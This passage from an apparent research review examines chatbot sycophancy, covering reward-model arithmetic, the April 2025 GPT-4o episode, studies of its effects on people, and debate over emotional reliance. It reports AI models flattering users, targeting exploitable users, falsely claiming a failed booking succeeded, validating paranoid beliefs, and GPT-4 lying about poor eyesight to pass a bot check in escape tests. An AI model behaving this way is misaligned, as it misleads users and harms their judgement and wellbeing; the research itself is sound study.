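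*chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

A preference of 56% corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 in favour of agreement. The developers then train the chatbot to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and training works perfectly, the odds that the chatbot agrees with the user change like this:

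*new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)*

A chatbot that used to agree half the time had odds of 1 to 1. If β is 0.1, its odds rise to about 11 to 1, so it agrees about 92% of the time. If β is 0.5, it agrees only about 62% of the time. The raters were the same, so the difference comes entirely from how hard the developers optimised.

The user then reads a fluent, approving reply that confirms her mistake. She may click the thumbs-up button, and if the company trains on users' ratings, her click can make the model more likely to agree with the next person who makes a similar claim.

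In real training, raters reward other qualities too. If they also favoured accurate answers by a score of 0.24, the two preferences would cancel out and training would not push the chatbot towards agreeing with her.

The raters' preference also seems to be weaker and less consistent than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how strongly answers validated the user in three large collections of human choices. Many pairs of answers were equally validating. Where they differed, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in two of the collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the public voting site Chatbot Arena. In the third, Community Alignment, which gathers choices from five countries, the figure was about 52%.

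Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated cases where the user deserved agreement from cases where she didn't. The preference for validating answers was often strongest when the user was right, which is reasonable. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more validating answer won more often on Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, while the less validating answer had a slight edge in Community Alignment.

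These results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters like flattery. The problem remains, since a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general. Developers can act on these results by choosing their raters carefully and checking which kinds of agreement their data reward.

### What researchers measured before 2025

Ajeya Cotra, who then studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early warning in "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021). She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a fortune and has to hire an adult to manage it. Some applicants are saints who care about the child's long-term interests, some are sycophants who will do whatever wins the child's approval, and some are schemers with plans of their own. The child can't tell them apart in an interview, just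 as people may not be able to tell why a powerful AI performs well in training.

In Cotra's analogy, the flattered child stands for humanity trying to supervise machines more capable than itself. In her argument, sycophancy matters because it could corrupt that supervision. She ran no experiments on models or people.

A year later, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the behaviour in existing models in "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" (2022). They gave models multiple-choice questions about subjects such as politics and philosophy, each introduced by an imaginary user with a stated view. The models tended to pick the answer that fitted the user's view. The study measured which answers the models chose, and it involved no real users.

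That was a narrow test, and it left open whether commercial chatbots did the same in ordinary use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to find out. Perez supervised the work, and Mrinank Sharma later led the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

- When a user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
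- When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's LLaMA 2.
- When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet if asked directly.

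Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

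"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the endorsement if the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The quality of the correction evidently made a large difference, so part of the remedy may be to teach models to write better corrections.

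Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some forms increased. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed. The researchers concluded that human preferences were one cause among several.

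One experiment did involve people. Crowdworkers chose between responses that endorsed a misconception and responses that corrected it, and they chose less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether independent people without expert knowledge could recognise a convincing falsehood, because developers depend on such people to supervise models. The experiment couldn't show what happens to someone who already believes the falsehood and is told she is right.

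This was a reasonable way to study Cotra's problem. It also meant that the research was about overseers rather than users, in the terms Christiano had used when answering Dai.

### Training on users' own approval

A company can instead train its chatbot on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined how this might go wrong, about five months before the GPT-4o episode. It cited research on recommender systems by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans as related work.

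Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a bad answer could earn a user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the model more likely to produce conversations like the approved ones and less likely to produce ones like the rejected ones, and the cycle repeated.

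| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success, when the booking tool had in fact failed | Claim that it had made the booking, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the choice | Omit the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
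| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few cycles. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users sensible, so that they rewarded good advice. When only 2% remained easy to exploit, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else suitable advice. The training rewarded this because the model could get the highest total score only by treating the two groups differently.

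Standard tests largely failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had published, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores. A test that averages over typical prompts will not detect a fault that appears only with unusual users.

Two obvious remedies also had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, though it improved the models' test scores. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

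Williams and colleagues asked some models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so we can't tell from it whether the model was misguided or manipulative. That shows how difficult it would be to apply Christiano's definition of alignment by reading a model's written reasoning.

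No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues explained that repeatedly releasing such models and collecting people's ratings would have been very expensive and perhaps unethical. In the risky-choice setting they did record whether the user went ahead, which is closer to measuring how a person fares than judging the model's answer is, but that user was another language model. The experiments show what training can produce if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do so or how badly those people fare.

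### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It published two accounts of what followed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and briefly explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail.

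The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of users' feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the earlier arithmetic, this is like lowering the score for accuracy and raising the one for agreement. OpenAI was examining its own mistake, and outsiders could not inspect the training to confirm its explanation.

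The company had checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts at OpenAI | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
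| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The trial was a poor way to detect this fault because it measured approval, which the new training signal also rewarded. A more flattering model was therefore likely to do well in training and in the trial.

The testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. A few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. OpenAI weighed this against the update's good results and released it, which it later wrote was the wrong decision.

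OpenAI's required pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release mainly covered people misusing the model to do harm. Mądry had described the same idea of risk when he explained how OpenAI divided its safety teams. That idea left out well-meaning users whom the model harms by pleasing them.

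OpenAI acted quickly once the update was in use. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

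According to the second account, the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect mental health and emotional reliance. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

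Memory may have made sycophancy worse for some users, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. Later experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues make such an effect more plausible. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before their message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when that person wasn't the user, whereas a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Every test consisted of one message and one reply, so the figures don't show how the effect develops over months.

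The April update was misaligned by Christiano's definition. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the updated model was sycophantic anyway. Alignment researchers could therefore count the episode as an example of the problem they studied. But the company had also chosen to reward users' approval in training and to rely on that approval when deciding on the release, so the fault was not only in the model.

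### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the effects on people directly. The team included computer scientists, a psychologist and a specialist in human-computer interaction. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, which it can do even while contradicting her. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it has disagreed with her statement but affirmed her actions.

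They first tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the poster behaved badly in every case, but the models affirmed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature or lying about when a document was sent.

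Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of this chatbot to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models and another to disagree with users.

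| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. On a scale from 1 to 7, the live chat changed people's belief that they were right by about one point and their willingness to make amends by about half a point. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

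People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". A company running a trial like OpenAI's would collect these ratings, which went up as people's judgement got worse.

The first experiment also compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how strongly participants believed they were right or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them. These results count against the idea that anthropomorphism makes a single piece of flattery more persuasive. A human-like manner could still do harm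 by keeping people talking to a chatbot for months, which a single-session experiment can't test.

The results have other limits, several of which Cheng and colleagues point out. All the participants were in the United States, and people in another culture might judge the quarrels differently. There was no neutral condition, because people tended to read supposedly neutral replies as support. Without one, the experiments can't separate how much flattery made people feel right from how much criticism made them feel wrong. The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the evidence. The researchers asked people whether they would use the model again, which doesn't show that anyone depends on it or has given up friends for it.

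Even with these limits, the study measured a change in people, which tests of models could not do, and found it in ordinary adults who had not been selected for any vulnerability.

### How a careful reasoner can be misled

Some people spiral into delusion even after they suspect their chatbot of flattery. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He and Allan Brooks both began to wonder whether their chatbots were merely agreeing with them, but both kept spiralling. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether such people must be reasoning badly. They built a mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian user, who changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

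In their example, vaccines are safe, but the user doesn't know this. Each day brings two relevant news items. Because vaccines are safe, each item has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If they were dangerous, these chances would be reversed. In each round of conversation, the user states an opinion, which she picks at random according to her confidence in each possibility. The chatbot then reports one news item, and she updates her belief.

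She starts at even odds. Since an alarming item is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, each alarming report multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring report divides them by 1.5. She is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous after one alarming report, 69% after two, and 77% after three. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99%. This takes 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, because 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130, and odds of 130 to 1 are just over 99%.

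An impartial chatbot picks one of the two items at random, so 60% of its reports are reassuring and she usually learns the truth. The chance that alarming reports ever outnumber reassuring ones by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose that the chatbot never lies but always picks the item that better supports the opinion she has just stated. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can report an alarming item unless both items are reassuring. Both are reassuring 36% of the time, so it reports alarm the other 64%. If she says that vaccines are safe, it reports alarm only when both items are alarming, which is 16% of the time. Let *q* be her confidence that vaccines are dangerous. Then:

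*chance of an alarming report = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q*

At even odds this is 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot. But it rises with her confidence and passes 50% once she is about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous. From then on, true reports push her further into the false belief on average. She reaches that point when she has received three more alarming reports than reassuring ones, which can easily happen by chance early in a conversation.

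Solving the model with these settings and no limit on rounds gives the following chances of a catastrophic spiral for a user who assumes the chatbot is impartial.

| How the chatbot chooses what to report | Chance of a catastrophic spiral |
|---|---|
| Always picks a true item at random | 0.8% |
| Picks the true item that suits her in half of its replies, and a random one otherwise | 6% |
| Always picks the true item that suits her | 15% |
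| Always reports whatever suits her, true or not | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, stopping each after 100 rounds, which left less time to spiral. Even a chatbot that flattered in a tenth of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. They cite, only as a rough guide, an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70% of the time, which would put real chatbots well above that level.

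They also compared the flattering chatbot with one that made things up at random. The random chatbot caused some spirals too, but significantly fewer. Its errors don't depend on what the user believes, whereas each report from the flattering chatbot depends on the belief that its previous report strengthened.

Then they warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she tried to work out how often it was while also learning about vaccines. The warning greatly reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. She was most at risk from moderately sycophantic chatbots, because she soon detected extreme sycophancy. After the warning, a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias.

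The model explains how a spiral can happen without stupidity or illness, but its user is "ideal" only in how she reasons. The unwarned user wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and she has no other source of information. Chandra and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but someone who phones her sister or a doctor has evidence that the user in the model lacks. The man who became manic after taking drugs had stopped listening to such people, so his situation was closer to the model's than most users' would be.

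The model also does not estimate how often spirals occur in real life. Its settings are arbitrary, and it leaves out mood, sleep and attachment, all of which mattered in Ms. A's case. It supports the narrower conclusion that stopping a chatbot from making false statements would not be enough to prevent the harm.

### Whether the research made the repair quicker

Researchers knew a likely cause of sycophancy by 2023. In November 2024, Williams and colleagues warned specifically about training on users' ratings, and a few months later OpenAI added a training signal based on such ratings without testing for sycophancy, the most obvious side effect. Until then, alignment researchers had measured almost only models' answers, reward models' scores and raters' choices.

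However, there is a good argument that this research was useful because it concentrated on models. When GPT-4o began flattering people, researchers had already named the behaviour, proposed a plausible mechanism and published tests for it. Within about a week, OpenAI had identified its new feedback signal as a likely contributor and promised to add sycophancy to its release checks. It later reported the reduction in sycophantic replies with GPT-5 as a percentage, which was possible only because engineers could count them. A year-long study of lonely users would not have shown which reward signal to change. Emotional reliance had no comparable body of research on models, and OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests almost six months after it made its promise about sycophancy.

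I find this argument convincing about the diagnosis but less convincing about the speed of the withdrawal. OpenAI noticed the problem by monitoring how people used the update and what they said about it, and fixed it by restoring the old version. Neither step required a theory of sycophancy. Even without one, an engineer who knew what had changed in the update would probably have suspected the new rating signal.

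The failure in April also had more to do with OpenAI's release process than with a gap in research. The flattery was blatant and affected users generally, unlike the targeted manipulation that the tests by Williams and colleagues missed. A test like those published in 2023 would probably have caught it. OpenAI didn't need experiments on people to know that it should test for sycophancy, because its own Model Spec already described the problem.

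The company did need such experiments to know how much the flattery mattered. Without them, it could treat a few testers' unease as a question of style and weigh it against good ratings. Cheng and colleagues have since shown that the same replies can earn good ratings and worsen users' judgement. That finding would have been a strong reason to trust the testers.

Repairing the harm also requires evidence about people. Restoring the old model changed the chatbot's later replies, but did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a medication on its advice. In August 2025, Georgetown Law asked companies how they had informed individual users who received dangerous sycophantic replies and, if they hadn't, why not. OpenAI's two accounts describe changes to training, testing and communication about updates, but no attempt to find or contact such users.

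Testing models also cannot show how much sycophancy is safe. OpenAI's figure of less than 6% for GPT-5 comes from replies to prompts written to provoke flattery, so it is not directly comparable to the rates in Chandra and colleagues' model. To set a limit, a company would have to follow people who use models with different rates of sycophancy and see what happens to their beliefs and relationships.

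## Whether the classification delayed work on harm to users

Alignment researchers published tests for sycophancy in 2022 and 2023, but OpenAI did not promise to run such tests before releases until May 2025. Critics of alignment research make the broader charge that tests and safeguards for anthropomorphism, overreliance and emotional harm would have come earlier if alignment researchers had not classed these harms as near-term issues or left them to AI ethics.

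### What the critics wrote

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, come closest to this claim. They worry about addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through overreliance, and write that such risks are "rarely addressed, if at all, in the AI safety and alignment literature". They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. In 2025, more than 2,000 of about 18,000 papers dealt with AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on lost skills. Seven US and Chinese developers also wrote little about either in the technical documents they published between 2022 and 2025.

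Chalkidis and Søgaard's search probably missed some relevant work. They don't list sycophancy among their topics, and they didn't search human-computer interaction conferences. They describe their counts as an approximation of general trends. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be a small share of safety research.

In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay republished by The Gradient, Dai (2023) wrote that alignment research seemed "under-equipped" for suffering that is "widespread, concrete, and acute". She called intent alignment "deceptively convenient", partly because it assumes that the intent is known and undisputed. She also thought that financial incentives often turned alignment research into disguised product development, and that training on human feedback produced chatbots that sounded good rather than ones that were good. Her objection that alignment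 researchers were too close to the product differs from the charge of delay, which implies that they neglected it.

Dai's examples of harm come from criminal justice and healthcare, and she doesn't discuss lonely or deluded users. But she argues that in every scenario in which AI destroys humanity, people have first handed consequential decisions over to algorithms. If she is right, researchers who feared extinction had their own reason to study why people trust these systems too much. Yet *The Gradient: The Artificiality of Alignment*, a forum post sharing her essay, describes it as a perspective from "AI ethics/fairness", although most of the essay is about alignment.

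Neither work claims that the classification caused a delay. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect. Companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers, and on risks they can reduce in ways that make a product more attractive. Some harms are easier to identify than others, researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and academics tend to follow the industry's agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list relies heavily on their own perceptions. It doesn't include how alignment researchers classified problems, so the claim that the classification delayed work would need separate evidence.

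### A dated record

The table gives early dates for each harm. It follows OpenAI because that company's published documents allow the clearest comparison over time.

| | Anthropomorphism | Overreliance | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers list it as a risk of language models | 2021 | 2021 | 2021, in part |
| OpenAI discusses it in a system card | March 2023, as advice to other developers | March 2023 | August 2024 |
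| Researchers run an experiment on people | 1990s, with computers; March 2025, with ChatGPT's voices | 2024, with consultants learning new skills | March 2025 |
| OpenAI reports a standard safety test | Not among its 13 categories in October 2025 | Not among those categories | October 2025 |
| A law or major lawsuit addresses it | November 2025, New York's law on companion chatbots | 2024, the EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems | October 2024, a lawsuit against Character.AI |

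In March 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which described the model's risks and the tests the company had run. OpenAI expected overreliance to grow as models improved, because users would find mistakes harder to spot, and warned that people might lose important skills. But it said the remedy depended especially on other developers who built products with GPT-4. It urged them not to imply that the system was human, and to consider how changes in its "style, tone, or perceived personality" might affect users. Two years later, OpenAI itself changed ChatGPT's personality with an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic.

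OpenAI gave no test score for overreliance. It mentioned early studies suggesting that one of its remedies, GPT-4's frequent hedging, could backfire because users might come to trust the model more for sounding cautious.

In the same document, OpenAI described how Christiano's Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested whether GPT-4 might escape control. The centre had early access to several versions of the model and checked whether they could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one test, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. By contrast, the section on overreliance consisted mostly of advice.

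OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows a similar contrast. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, used 14 tasks to test whether the model was capable of scheming against its overseers. The card discussed emotional reliance under "Societal Impacts" and gave no score for it. OpenAI reported that early testers had used language that might show a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and said it intended to study the subject further.

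The difficulty of measurement explains this better than the classification does. The GPT-4o card reports that OpenAI tested whether the model worked equally well for people with different accents, and whether it would guess personal traits from a voice. Training raised the share of correct responses on the second test from 60% to 84%. Both tests cover typical subjects of AI ethics and concern harm from existing products, so a "near-term" label didn't stop OpenAI from measuring them. A tester can find such faults in a single reply, but would have to follow people for weeks to find out whether they were becoming dependent.

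### The first scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two tests that hadn't existed when the company launched its August model. One covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades each reply against OpenAI's policies. The company used the tests to compare the August model with an update from 3 October.

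| Share of acceptable replies | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Expressed intent to self-harm (existing test) | 87.4% | 93.3% |

Unacceptable replies on emotional reliance fell from 49.3% to 2.4% in seven weeks, which suggests OpenAI could have reduced them earlier if it had decided to measure them. The August model did much better on self-harm, for which a test already existed, than on emotional reliance.

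The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually score higher on questions chosen because an old model got them wrong, even if it is no better overall. OpenAI also says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

### Laws and lawsuits

Regulators and families acted before OpenAI had these tests. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its fictional-character chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide.

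When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it said it was working on better measures of how its models handled emotional distress. The Raine lawsuit was filed later that month, so it can't have started this work, though it may have sped it up. OpenAI published its scores two months after the lawsuit.

Laws came later still. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar provisions and also requires operators to remind children at least every three hours to take a break.

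Chalkidis and Søgaard wrote that only China had directly addressed addiction to AI. California's reminders are a partial exception, but the Chinese rules go further, with limits on time spent and checks on users' mental state. The South China Morning Post reported that companies were withdrawing products before those rules took effect on 15 July ("ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom", July 2026).

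European law deals more clearly with overreliance than with attachment. The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. But the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act also bans some forms of manipulation. Chalkidis and Søgaard think this ban would not cover addiction because nobody intends it. That reading may be too narrow, since the Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities when the effect is significant harm. But the vulnerabilities it lists are age, disability, and social or economic situation, so it might not protect a lonely adult with a good job.

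### OpenAI and MIT's studies of ChatGPT users

OpenAI had promised to study emotional reliance, and in March 2025 it published two projects on the subject that it ran with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, an analysis of more than 3 million conversations. The researchers used a language model to look for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name, and no person read the conversations.

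Phang and colleagues focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to the model aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", meaning anyone who was among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

A survey of 4,076 people from the two groups found a smaller difference. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group gave such answers. The survey may have missed many of the most attached users because it was voluntary and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode had started on phones.

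The second project was a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

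The table shows how some of the groups differed at the end, after adjusting for each person's daily time using the chatbot and starting score.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

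These effects are statistically significant but small, and they don't support a simple explanation based on anthropomorphism. The chatbot designed to be the most emotionally engaging was associated with the lowest dependence, and people who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

However, if a warmer voice keeps people talking longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, adjusting for time leaves out that harm. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice faded at high levels of use.

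People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Critics of chatbots cite this result most readily, but Fang and colleagues didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so some people may have used it more because they were already becoming lonelier. Loneliness at the start also very strongly predicted loneliness at the end. A person who began one point higher on the scale finished about 0.88 points higher.

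Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant talked to ChatGPT for little more than five minutes a day. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether talking to a chatbot all night is harmful.

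### Anthropic's study of real conversations

In a 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that users often rated risky exchanges highly. They also looked for signs of actual harm. They counted a user's beliefs as distorted if, for example, the user adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed and acted on it. They counted an action as distorted if the user sent a message that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

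Sharma and colleagues found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't necessarily go back and tell it. They also saw signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations.

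Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and less often by inventing things outright. In one group of conversations, Claude confirmed users' fears of surveillance over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a plot. In another, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its words almost unchanged and came straight back for the next message. Most patterns of distorted belief escalated during the conversation.

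The measurements rely on Anthropic's own models. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study also can't show what would have happened to these users without Claude.

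In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, but different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust the models more.

### Four other explanations for the delay

Commercial pressure is the most obvious alternative explanation for any delay. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that encouraging users to take a break reduces traffic and possibly income. They also observe that chatbots on free plans already stop answering after a certain amount of use, because answers cost money. Companies could therefore have used existing technology to set limits for users' wellbeing. Anthropic has let some of its models end certain conversations out of concern for the models' welfare, and Chalkidis and Søgaard complain that people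 have no comparable protection.

In *Overreliance as a service*, Horning interprets OpenAI's warning about overreliance as an advertisement to customers that the product will be very convincing. He suggests that dependence may be an expected benefit of the company's business model. The warning fits this interpretation, but it could also reflect sincere concern. OpenAI later helped publish evidence that its heaviest users were more dependent, which is hard to explain if it wanted only to encourage dependence.

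Commercial pressure and the classification may also have combined to delay work on harm to users. A company that benefits from engagement has little reason to object when its alignment researchers say that users' attachment to chatbots is outside their field. If both contributed, removing the classification alone would have achieved less than critics suppose.

Another explanation is that chatbots had too few heavy users before 2023. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, finding 500 attached users to study would have meant screening about 330,000 people. Replika had enough users for such a study, but alignment researchers didn't work there. The shortage of heavy users is a good reason for the lack of large studies before ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which had 400 million weekly users by February 2025, didn't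 test its models for emotional reliance until October of that year.

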